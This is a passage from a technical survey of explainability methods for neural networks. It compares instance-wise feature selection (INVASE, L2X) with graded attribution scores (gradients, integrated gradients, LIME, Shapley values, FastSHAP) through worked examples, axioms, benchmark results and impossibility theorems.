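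Subtracting the baseline's loss makes the gradient less noisy. Without the baseline, the loss for the mask (1, 0) would be 0.39 when the label is "flu" and 2.57 when it is "no flu", a gap of 2.19. With it, the gap is 0.98. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the baseline's loss is the same whichever mask INVASE draws and the gradient of $\log \pi$ averages to zero. For fever, the gradient of $\log \pi$ is 0.1 with probability 0.9 and −0.9 with probability 0.1.

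*Explainability as statistical inference* also points out that INVASE's overall objective is in effect to minimise the predictor's loss plus the penalty, because the baseline only reduces the variance of the gradient estimates. L2X minimises its predictor's loss with no penalty.

Each training step takes a small batch of instances, draws one mask for each, computes the losses and updates all three networks. After training, only the selector is needed. The selector's probabilities, like L2X's weights, are not graded scores.

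### The mask and the labels

The predictor's inputs include the mask. Yoon added it because INVASE, like L2X, replaces dropped features with zeros, and the mask lets the predictor distinguish a missing value from a real zero. This solves L2X's difficulty with yes-or-no features such as chills. The mask also gives the predictor direct access to the selector's decisions, which depend on the whole instance.

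In the flu example, with a penalty of 0.1 bits per feature, the ideal rule keeps one symptom for patients who have both or neither, and nothing for the rest. If the selector keeps fever, the predictor receives "fever: yes" only when the patient also has chills. It can therefore learn to output 0.9, although fever alone justifies only 0.82. The loss difference then falls to zero, as if fever were a perfectly sufficient explanation.

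Covert and colleagues trace this kind of error to training on masks that depend on the input. A predictor can stand in for the conditional distribution only if the masks are independent of the data. Jethani and colleagues say the predictor adapts to the selector until it can map masks to predictions.

The training target also affects which features INVASE keeps. As published, INVASE trains the predictor and the baseline on true labels, without using the network being explained. It therefore keeps features that predict the label in the data, whether or not the network uses them.

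Yoon allows INVASE to be used either to select predictive features, when $Y$ comes from a data set, or to explain a trained model, when $Y$ comes from that model. To explain a network, the user has to replace the labels with the network's outputs. A later software package by Yoon and colleagues takes an already trained model and explains it.

| | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|
| Size control | Fixed budget $k$, the same for every instance | Price $\lambda$ per kept feature, so the size varies |
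| Gradient | Gumbel-softmax: less noisy, but biased by the smoothing | Score function: unbiased, but noisy even with a baseline |
| Training target | The explained network's output probabilities | True labels, unless the user substitutes the network's outputs |
| Cost | Two networks to train | Three networks to train, and a much longer training time |

Training time depends partly on the software. Sun and Wang rewrote INVASE in PyTorch, a newer programming library, and their version ran four to five times faster than the original.

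### Six synthetic data sets

Yoon and colleagues tested INVASE on six artificial data sets that are now a standard benchmark for selection methods. Each instance has 11 features, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) gives the probability of class 1 as $1/(1 + e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ depends on the data set.

| Data set | $\gamma$ | Relevant features |
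|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | $X_1 X_2$ | 2 |
| Syn2 | $X_3^2 + X_4^2 + X_5^2 + X_6^2 - 4$ | 4 |
| Syn3 | $-10\sin(2X_7) + 2\lvert X_8\rvert + X_9 + e^{-X_{10}}$ | 4 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn2 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3 | 3 or 5 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if $X_{11} < 0$, otherwise Syn3 | 5 |

The first three sets are close to the XOR, orange skin and nonlinear additive data that Chen and colleagues used for L2X, though the sine term in the L2X version has a coefficient of −100. In Syn4 to Syn6, $X_{11}$ is a *switch feature*, whose sign determines which other features matter. It counts as relevant in every instance of those three sets, so Syn4 has three or five relevant features rather than two or four.

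Yoon's thesis prints the Syn3 formula without the exponential. That version can produce negative probabilities, so the form above is presumably the intended one.

### The original results

Yoon and colleagues trained on 10,000 instances of each data set and tested on another 10,000. The table gives the true positive rate and the false discovery rate, in percent, for INVASE and four of the seven methods they compared it with. "Tree" is an ensemble of decision trees that produces one global list of features.

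| Data set | INVASE | L2X | SHAP | LIME | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 60.4 / 39.6 | 13.8 / 86.2 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 90.9 / 9.1 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 65.2 / 31.9 | 40.7 / 49.4 | 54.7 / 39.0 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 62.9 / 33.7 | 41.1 / 50.6 | 56.8 / 37.5 |
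| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 71.2 / 28.8 | 50.5 / 49.5 | 60.0 / 40.0 |

INVASE has the best results on all three switch data sets. On Syn3 it misses some relevant features that LIME and the trees find, although Yoon states that it outperforms every other method on both kinds of data.

The other methods needed the number of features to keep as an input. Yoon gives this number as four for Syn1 to Syn5 and five for Syn6, but four can't be right for Syn1. Only two features matter there, so a method that keeps four has an FDR of at least 50%. L2X's FDR is zero, so it must have kept two.

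Flexible size explains only part of INVASE's lead over L2X. On Syn4, a perfect ranking cut off at four features would keep one irrelevant feature in half the instances and miss one relevant feature in the other half, scoring 90% TPR and 12.5% FDR. L2X scored 79.5% and 21.8%, so the fixed budget explains roughly half of its errors. The largest gap in TPR between the two methods is on Syn3, where something other than size control must be responsible, because every instance has exactly four relevant features and L2X's budget is also four.

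Yoon also splits the results by the sign of $X_{11}$. On the Syn4 instances with five relevant features, INVASE had a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 0.4%. On those with three, its TPR was 99.5%, but its FDR was 24.6%. A perfect method with a budget of four would have an FDR of 25% on these instances, because it would keep one irrelevant feature alongside the three relevant ones. So INVASE still over-explained them, though less than L2X, whose FDR was 28.9% with a budget of three and 46.0% with a budget of five.

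On Syn5, INVASE made the opposite error and left out relevant features. For instances with three relevant features, its TPR was only 69.2%, mainly because it almost never kept the switch feature.

When Yoon and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features, for a total of 100, L2X's TPR on Syn1 fell from 100% to 6.1%, while INVASE still had perfect scores on Syn1 to Syn3. INVASE did much worse on Syn4, with 66.3% TPR and 40.5% FDR, and on Syn5, with 73.2% and 23.7%. SHAP found only 4.4% of the relevant features on Syn1, possibly because the network it was explaining had barely learned to use them. An ordinary network trained on all 100 features had an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive instance above a random negative one, of only 0.578 on Syn1, compared with 0.686 for a network given only the two relevant features.

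These figures depend considerably on how training went. When Sun and Wang reran INVASE on the 11-feature data, its FDR on Syn4 was 1.6%, compared with 10.3% originally, and its TPR was nearly the same. With 100 features, INVASE found only 27.0% of the relevant features on Syn4 in their rerun, compared with 66.3% originally.

They then changed the training schedule so that $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises gradually, and the penalty at first favours keeping half the features instead of none. With 11 features, this raised the TPR on Syn5 from 82.1% to 99.3%. A selector that dropped the switch feature, $X_{11}$, whenever only two other features were relevant could reach at most about 83%, so the selector trained on the new schedule must have kept $X_{11}$ nearly every time. On the 100-feature version of Syn4, the selector trained this way kept every relevant feature, but 43% of the features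 it kept were irrelevant.

### Predictions and patient records

Yoon and colleagues also used INVASE to prepare data for prediction. They selected features for each instance and trained a new network on only those features. On Syn4 with 100 features, the new network reached an AUROC of 0.787, while a network given exactly the seven features that matter anywhere in Syn4 reached 0.774. They credit instance-wise selection with the improvement. But on this data set INVASE missed a third of the relevant features, and 40% of those it kept were irrelevant. The selector had seen the whole instance, so the pattern of kept features may have carried some of the information.

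The medical tests used true outcomes as labels, so their results describe the data, not the behaviour of a network being explained. One data set, MAGGIC, covers 40,409 heart failure patients with 31 features each, and the label is whether the patient died. INVASE kept 42.5% of the features on average, or about 13, which is still a long explanation for a clinician to read. It kept about 16 for patients with diabetes and 12 for those without, which a method that selects a fixed number of features could not do.

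Nobody knows which features are relevant for these patients, so Yoon and colleagues compared predictive accuracy instead. For death within three years, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.720 for a network that used every feature. For death within five years, the figures were 0.740 and 0.730. L2X, used the same way, reached 0.609 at three years and 0.607 at five. This suggests that INVASE discarded more than half of each record without losing predictive accuracy, while L2X discarded much of what the outcome depended on.

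## The case for graded scores

INVASE kept about 13 features for the average heart failure patient but did not rank them or show which ones raised the estimated risk. Graded scores do both. With some methods, the scores also add up exactly to the change in the output from a reference value, so a reader can check that they account for the whole change.

Several kinds of graded score can also be computed directly from the explained network. L2X trains two extra networks and INVASE trains three, so a strange explanation may result from a flaw in the selector or the predictor. Computing a gradient requires no extra networks, no further training and no tuning of a penalty weight.

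*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives two examples where importance scores revealed something that a mask would probably have hidden. One network graded diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on the lesions, but were negative inside each lesion and positive around its edge, which suggests the network was responding to the boundary. The other network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given protein. Several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

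### Five methods and their questions

The simplest score is the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, often called *gradient saliency*:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every feature. But a network's output can level off, and the gradient is then zero even for a feature that raised the output a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0.

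*Occlusion* drops one feature and measures how far the output falls. In the notation of the first section, where $u(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ remain and $D$ is the full set of features,

$$\phi_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing one feature at a time takes one run of the network per feature, plus one for the full instance. Each score measures how the output changes when that feature alone is missing, so the method undervalues features that can substitute for one another. In the review with the two adjectives "good" and "nice", the output is 0.7. Dropping "nice" lowers it to 0.6 and dropping "good" changes nothing, so "nice" scores 0.1 and "good" scores 0, which leaves most of the 0.7 unexplained.

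*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, avoids the problem of flat regions by collecting gradients along a path. The path is a straight line from a *baseline* $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, to the instance $x$. A black image is a common baseline for pictures. The score is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

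The score measures how much of the total change in the output came through each feature as all the features moved together from the baseline to their actual values. For the function that levels off, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and zero along the second half, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in the output. A sum over 20 to 300 points usually comes within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

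*LIME* asks which simple sum best imitates the network around one instance. Covert and colleagues describe the fit as a weighted regression on the outputs for different subsets of features:

$$\min_{\phi_0,\, \phi} \ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(u(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

Here $\phi_0$ is an intercept, and the other fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the scores. The weights $\pi(S)$ determine which combinations count most, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations. A common choice of $\Omega$ makes many coefficients exactly zero, so LIME can return a short list of scored features.

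*Shapley values* answer the question of how much a feature changes the output on average when features arrive one at a time in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\Big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\Big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$. In the two-adjective review, "nice" adds 0.7 if it arrives first and 0.1 if it arrives second, so its score is the average, 0.4. "Good" adds 0.6 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to the full 0.7.

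Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which applies this formula to trained models, and showed that LIME's regression produces exactly the Shapley values if $\Omega$ is zero and the weights are

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

Kernel SHAP fits its scores by weighted regression on a sample of feature subsets. The weights are infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fitted sum to match the model's output for both. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual weights are chosen by judgement and that its scores need not add up to the output.

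### One function worked through

The function $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$ shows how the methods differ. Every feature has a baseline of zero, and dropping a feature sets it to that baseline. The output is 2 for the first instance below, $(1, 1, 1)$, and 7 for the second, $(2, 3, 1)$.

| Method | Scores at (1, 1, 1) | Sum | Scores at (2, 3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 |
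| Occlusion | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | (6, 6, 1) | 13 |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½, 1) | 2 | (3, 3, 1) | 7 |
| Shapley values | (½, ½, 1) | 2 | (3, 3, 1) | 7 |

The gradient of $f$ is $(x_2, x_1, 1)$, which is $(1, 1, 1)$ at the first instance. Occlusion gives the same numbers there, but it does so by counting the product twice, since setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to zero removes all of it. The two methods differ at the second instance because the gradient gives the rate of change in $f$, while occlusion gives the total drop.

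On the straight path to $(1, 1, 1)$, all three features equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for $x_1$ is $\alpha$, and its average over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is ½. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is also ½, because $x_1$ adds 1 if $x_2$ has already been added, which is true in half of the orders, and 0 otherwise. The third feature adds 1 in every order. Both methods therefore split the product equally between its factors, and the scores add up to the output.

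LIME's scores depend on how it weights the subsets. With no penalty and equal weights for all eight subsets, it also returns (½, ½, 1), but with an intercept of −¼, so its linear model predicts 1.75 for an instance where the function gives 2. If only the full instance and the three subsets with one feature missing have weight, it returns the occlusion scores. Covert and colleagues prove that both results hold in general, although the scores from equal weights are usually Banzhaf values, a related measure from the study of voting power, rather than Shapley values.

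Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1 because $x_1$ is always smaller on the straight path from the baseline. The Shapley values are ½ each because the output stays at zero until both features have changed from their baseline values. They write that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

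### The axioms

Nobody knows the correct scores for a large network, so supporters of these two methods argue from general properties, or axioms, that any fair division should have. Sundararajan and colleagues use six:

- *Sensitivity (a)*: if the instance and the baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- *Sensitivity (b)*: if the function never depends on a feature, that feature gets zero.
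- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however different their internal workings.
- *Completeness*: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- *Linearity*: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sums of their scores.
- *Symmetry*: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the instance and the baseline, get equal scores.

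The gradient fails sensitivity (a) on the function that levels off. DeepLIFT, one of L2X's competitors in the synthetic tests, fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics on cost sharing to show that only *path methods* always satisfy sensitivity (b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. A path method collects gradients along a route from the baseline to the instance. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry.

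The best-known axioms for Shapley values are efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity. Efficiency corresponds to completeness. Symmetry means that features that always add the same amount to $u$ get equal scores, and dummy means that a feature that never adds anything gets zero. Additivity means that the scores for the sum of two functions $u$ are the sums of the separate scores. Lundberg and Lee use a different set for SHAP, which includes *consistency*. If a network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score must not fall. Without this property, a feature's score could fall even though the new version of the network depends on it more.

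Completeness does the most to make the scores meaningful. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) credits it with giving meaning to both the size and the sign of a score. With completeness, a score of 0.1 represents 0.1 units of the model's output, while the meaning of a LIME coefficient of 0.1 depends on the weights used to fit it. Selection methods have no equivalent result. Covert and colleagues found that these methods satisfy some analogous properties, but not enough to single out one method.

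The uniqueness results hold only under specific restrictions, though. Integrated gradients is unique only among methods that use one path. Shapley values satisfy the same axioms if a method may average over several paths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to the integrated gradients formula, but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The Shapley formula is likewise unique only once someone has chosen $u$, including whether to draw the missing values from the marginal or the conditional distribution.

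### Shapley values in a single pass

Kernel SHAP still has to run the network many times for each instance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training a single explainer to estimate Shapley values for any instance, as L2X trains one to select subsets of features. The explainer outputs a score for every feature and every class in one forward pass.

Training doesn't require any known Shapley values. For each instance, FastSHAP draws a random subset $S$, with the Shapley weights as probabilities, and compares the output on $S$ with the sum of the predicted scores for the features in $S$:

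$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(u(S) - u(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x; \theta)\Big)^2\right]$$

For $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, suppose FastSHAP draws the subset $\{1, 3\}$. The output on this subset is 1, while the Shapley values of its members add up to 1.5. No three scores can make the error zero for every subset, because adding scores can't reproduce the product $x_1 x_2$. But among all scores that add up to 2, the Shapley values give the smallest average error, so a sufficiently flexible explainer with enough data learns to output them.

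The scores for each prediction must sum to a set total, and FastSHAP can enforce this with a correction that spreads any shortfall equally over the features. If the explainer outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0.7) and the total should be 2.0, each score rises by 0.1. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values.

By default, FastSHAP also trains a surrogate, a network that plays the same role as L2X's predictor. Unlike L2X's predictor, the surrogate trains on random masks chosen independently of the instance. The pattern of missing features therefore carries no information about the instance, and the surrogate can approximate the conditional removal rule. FastSHAP can also use the explained network directly, replacing missing features with marginal draws or fixed values. On bank marketing data, its scores were accurate with all three removal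 rules.

On three other tabular datasets, covering news articles, a census and bankruptcies, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 evaluations per instance to match FastSHAP's accuracy. The difference is even larger for images. The table shows the times in minutes for two sets of photographs.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 146 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 explanations | 0.04 | 0.04 |
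| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 explanations | 454 | 1,090 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 explanations | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. Integrated gradients needs no training and takes less than a second for ten images, so anyone who wants quick scores and doesn't need Shapley values has little reason to train an explainer.

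The evidence that FastSHAP's image scores are accurate is indirect. Exact Shapley values can't feasibly be computed for images, so Jethani and colleagues removed or kept the highest-ranked regions and measured how often a separate evaluation network still predicted the original class. Removing FastSHAP's top regions lowered this rate more than removing those of any other method they tried. When they kept only the top regions, a version of Kernel SHAP that used the same kind of surrogate did better. Both tests depend only on how the regions are ranked. For images, the researchers also left out the correction that makes the scores add up to the model's output, a property that is part of the appeal of Shapley values.

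### Randomising the network

A map of scores can look convincing even if it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back to the input. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method explains what a network has learned, its scores should change substantially in both cases.

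The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to score coarse regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without a trained network.

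Integrated gradients had mixed results. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute value of their scores remained similar to the original. When the ranking took the signs of the scores into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline survives because the formula multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, whatever the network does, so on a handwritten digit only the strokes can have nonzero scores. This is a good reason not to judge a method by looking at heat maps, especially ones that show only the size of each score. The signed scores, however, did depend on the trained weights.

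Later work supports the gradient-based methods and weakens the test itself. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, is sensitive to random weights. The rank correlation for integrated gradients dropped close to zero once the last layer was random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failure on one data set is therefore a weak reason to reject a method altogether. Researchers still use the test, however. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports that they change considerably.

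The randomisation test also works poorly for trained explainers, whether they produce masks or graded scores. Once L2X is trained, its selector no longer uses the explained network, so randomising that network does not change its masks. The same is true of FastSHAP's scores. A fair test would have to retrain the explainer on the randomised network.

### What a score leaves open about small changes

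Suppose a bank's model uses only income, and it gives a loan applicant a 0.6 chance of approval, compared with 0.2 at the baseline income. By completeness, the score for income must be +0.4. But the model's output might still be rising at the applicant's income, or it might have peaked at a lower income and be falling. The score is +0.4 in both cases, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a higher income would help.

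Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, where linear means that, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. A user looks at the scores for one instance $x$ and tries to decide between two possible behaviours of the model as feature $j$ varies within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, for instance rising or falling. The theorem has two further assumptions:

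1. Feature $j$ can take every value in an interval that extends beyond this neighbourhood, and the baseline has some probability of falling in the part of the interval outside the neighbourhood.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the neighbourhood with any continuous function made of two linear pieces outside it.

Ordinary neural networks with ReLU units, which compute functions made of linear pieces, satisfy the second assumption for behaviours such as rising and falling. Under these conditions, for any rule that turns the scores into a decision,

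$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the first is present, each for its least favourable model. No rule based on the scores can guarantee better results than a coin toss. The proof works like the loan example. Whatever the model does near $x$, one can change it farther away to give feature $j$ any desired score.

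The theorem is about worst cases, and the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

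The theorem is a serious problem for common ways of using the scores. A positive SHAP value doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a value of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. But the theorem doesn't count against graded scores in general, because Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient, which is also a graded score, always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. The theorem doesn't favour selection either, because a mask has no sign and so can't distinguish a rising output from a falling one. A mask made by thresholding SHAP values also contains less information than the values themselves.

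The failure is partly due to completeness, the requirement that scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. This makes the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the instance, but the user in these tests is asking about the effect of a small change to the instance.

The direct way to find out whether a model's output is sensitive to a feature is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs needed. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. Five random trials detect it more than 90% of the time for one feature, but ten features that may matter only in combination require about 20,000 trials.

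*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of nearly identical features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The computer-checked proof starts from the fact that equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a ranking that is faithful to each model changes when the model is retrained. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked. The same trade-off applies to selection when it keeps one of the pair and drops the other. However, if the goal is to explain one particular network, changes in the ranking across retrained networks may accurately reflect differences between them.

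### Scores for features that change nothing

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues against Shapley values using sufficient subsets. It considers models whose features and outputs are all 0 or 1. A subset of features is sufficient for an instance if fixing those features at the instance's values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* to the instance if it belongs to at least one sufficient subset that would become insufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise, it is *irrelevant*.

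In the simplest example, the feature $x_1$ acts as a switch. The output equals $x_2$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1 = 0$. The Shapley calculation averages over all possible values of the missing features, with equal probability. The table shows the resulting scores for two instances.

| Instance | Output | Minimal sufficient subsets | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | {1, 2} | (−¼, −⅜, +⅛) |
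| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | {1, 2} and {2, 3} | (0, +⅜, +⅛) |

In the first instance the switch points to $x_2$, so $x_3$ is irrelevant, yet it has a score of +⅛. If we know only that $x_3 = 1$, the average output rises from ½ to ¾, because the switch might point to $x_3$. The Shapley value includes this case even though the switch points to $x_2$. In the second instance the switch is relevant but has a score of zero. Learning its value raises the average output by ¼ if only $x_2$ is known and lowers it by ¼ if only $x_3$ is known, and the two effects cancel.

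The example doesn't violate the dummy axiom, since $x_3$ does affect the average output when the switch is unknown. It shows that a Shapley value and a sufficient subset provide different information. The score of +⅛ is $x_3$'s average contribution when features are revealed in random order, but a nonzero score doesn't mean that $x_3$ could have changed this output. Cancellation also affects feature selection, and INVASE's objective gave an empty explanation for the patient with fever and no chills for a similar reason.

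*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function and an instance for which an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. This misranking matters more than a stray +⅛, because many users look only at the ranking. The proof doesn't show how often trained networks behave like these functions.

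Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values on models small enough to compute both. SHAP put every pair of features in the correct order for only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%), which had six to ten features each. For about 30% of the instances, at least nine pairs were in the wrong order. These errors come from SHAP's approximation, so they are a problem even for a user who accepts the Shapley value as the right measure.

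Their proposed replacement is itself a graded score that ranks features by how often they appear in minimal sufficient subsets, with more weight for smaller subsets. In the first instance above, $x_1$ and $x_2$ would score equally and $x_3$ would get zero. In the second, $x_2$ would come first because it appears in both subsets, and the switch would no longer score zero. The score can be slow to compute, since the number of minimal sufficient subsets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

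## Whether a feature predicts the output or is used by the network

L2X keeps the features that best predict the explained network's output across the data. A user who asks why the network gave a particular output usually wants to know which features it used. The two sets of features can differ when features are correlated, as fever and chills are in the flu example.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces the problem to two features. The network outputs its first input, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 or both are 1 with equal probability, as if a hospital had recorded the same test result in two columns.

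Suppose L2X explains the instance (1, 1) with $k = 1$. Each feature shares one bit of information with the output, so L2X's objective scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ equally. If L2X always keeps $x_2$, its predictor receives (0, 1) for this instance and (0, 0) for the other. The predictor learns to copy the second input and is always right. But the explained network outputs 0 for (0, 1), although it output 1 for the full instance. Post-hoc accuracy, measured by running the explained network on the masked input, would be only 50%, even though the selector maximises L2X's objective.

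Shapley values can also give credit to the copy, depending on how features are removed. Under conditional removal, keeping $x_2 = 1$ fixes $x_1$ at 1, so whichever feature is added first raises the average output from ½ to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of (¼, ¼). Under marginal removal, keeping only $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ random and the average output at ½. The copy adds nothing in either order, so the scores are (½, 0).

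| Removal rule | Output with only $x_1$ kept | Output with only $x_2$ kept | Best single feature | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | Tie | (¼, ¼) |
| Marginal | 1 | ½ | $x_1$ | (½, 0) |
| Zero | 1 | 0 | $x_1$ | (1, 0) |

In every row, the mask and the scores give the same answer about the copy. That answer depends on the removal rule, not on whether the explanation is keep-or-drop or graded. L2X belongs in the first row because it uses a trained predictor, and the SHAP software usually belongs in the second because it uses marginal draws.

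Predictive selection can even prefer a feature the network ignores to the features it uses. Suppose a network outputs the majority of three independent yes-or-no test results, each equally likely to be yes or no. A fourth feature, a doctor's summary, always matches the majority, but the network ignores it. Each test result shares 0.19 bits of information with the output, while the summary shares a full bit. With $k = 1$, L2X therefore keeps the summary and drops all three test results.

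### Inputs as causes of the output

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal removal on causal grounds. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by hand and leaves everything that doesn't depend on it unchanged. Judea Pearl's notation for this is $do(\cdot)$. If we set the inputs in $S$ by hand, the other inputs keep their usual distribution, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

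The right-hand side is marginal removal, so researchers also call it *interventional*. They call conditional removal *observational* because it describes what we would expect after only observing $x_S$.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a patient's true features from the numbers that someone enters into the program. A disease may cause a symptom, but inside the program both are inputs, and the only causal fact needed is that inputs cause the output. Typing a different number into the second column leaves the first column the same, so we can change one input alone even if the real features affect one another.

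Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and approximated it with marginal draws, which is exact when features are independent. Janzing and colleagues instead consider the marginal version correct and warn against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution.

The copy's score of ¼ doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to $u(S)$, not to the network $f$. Under conditional removal, revealing $x_2$ raises $u$ even though $f$ ignores $x_2$.

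### True to the model or true to the data

The drawback of marginal removal is that it runs the network on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur in the data, and training does little to determine the network's output on such inputs. A second network, $11x_1 - 10x_2$, gives the same output as the first on every real instance, but its marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) are 5.5 and −5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for risk management, where marginal removal can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

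A supporter of marginal removal can reply that the scores describe the second network correctly, because the network's output would jump from 1 to 11 if someone left the second column at 0. Whether the user should care depends on whether the two columns could differ in practice. If they are perfect copies, ordinary data can't show which column a network uses, so asking which one it uses only makes sense if we consider inputs outside the data or look inside the network.

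Covert and colleagues give a different defense of conditional removal, arguing that it is the only rule consistent with the standard axioms of probability and that it lets explanations be interpreted in terms of information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a compromise that intervenes but fills in the missing features only with realistic combinations of values. This doesn't help with the copied feature, since the only realistic value for $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ is 1.

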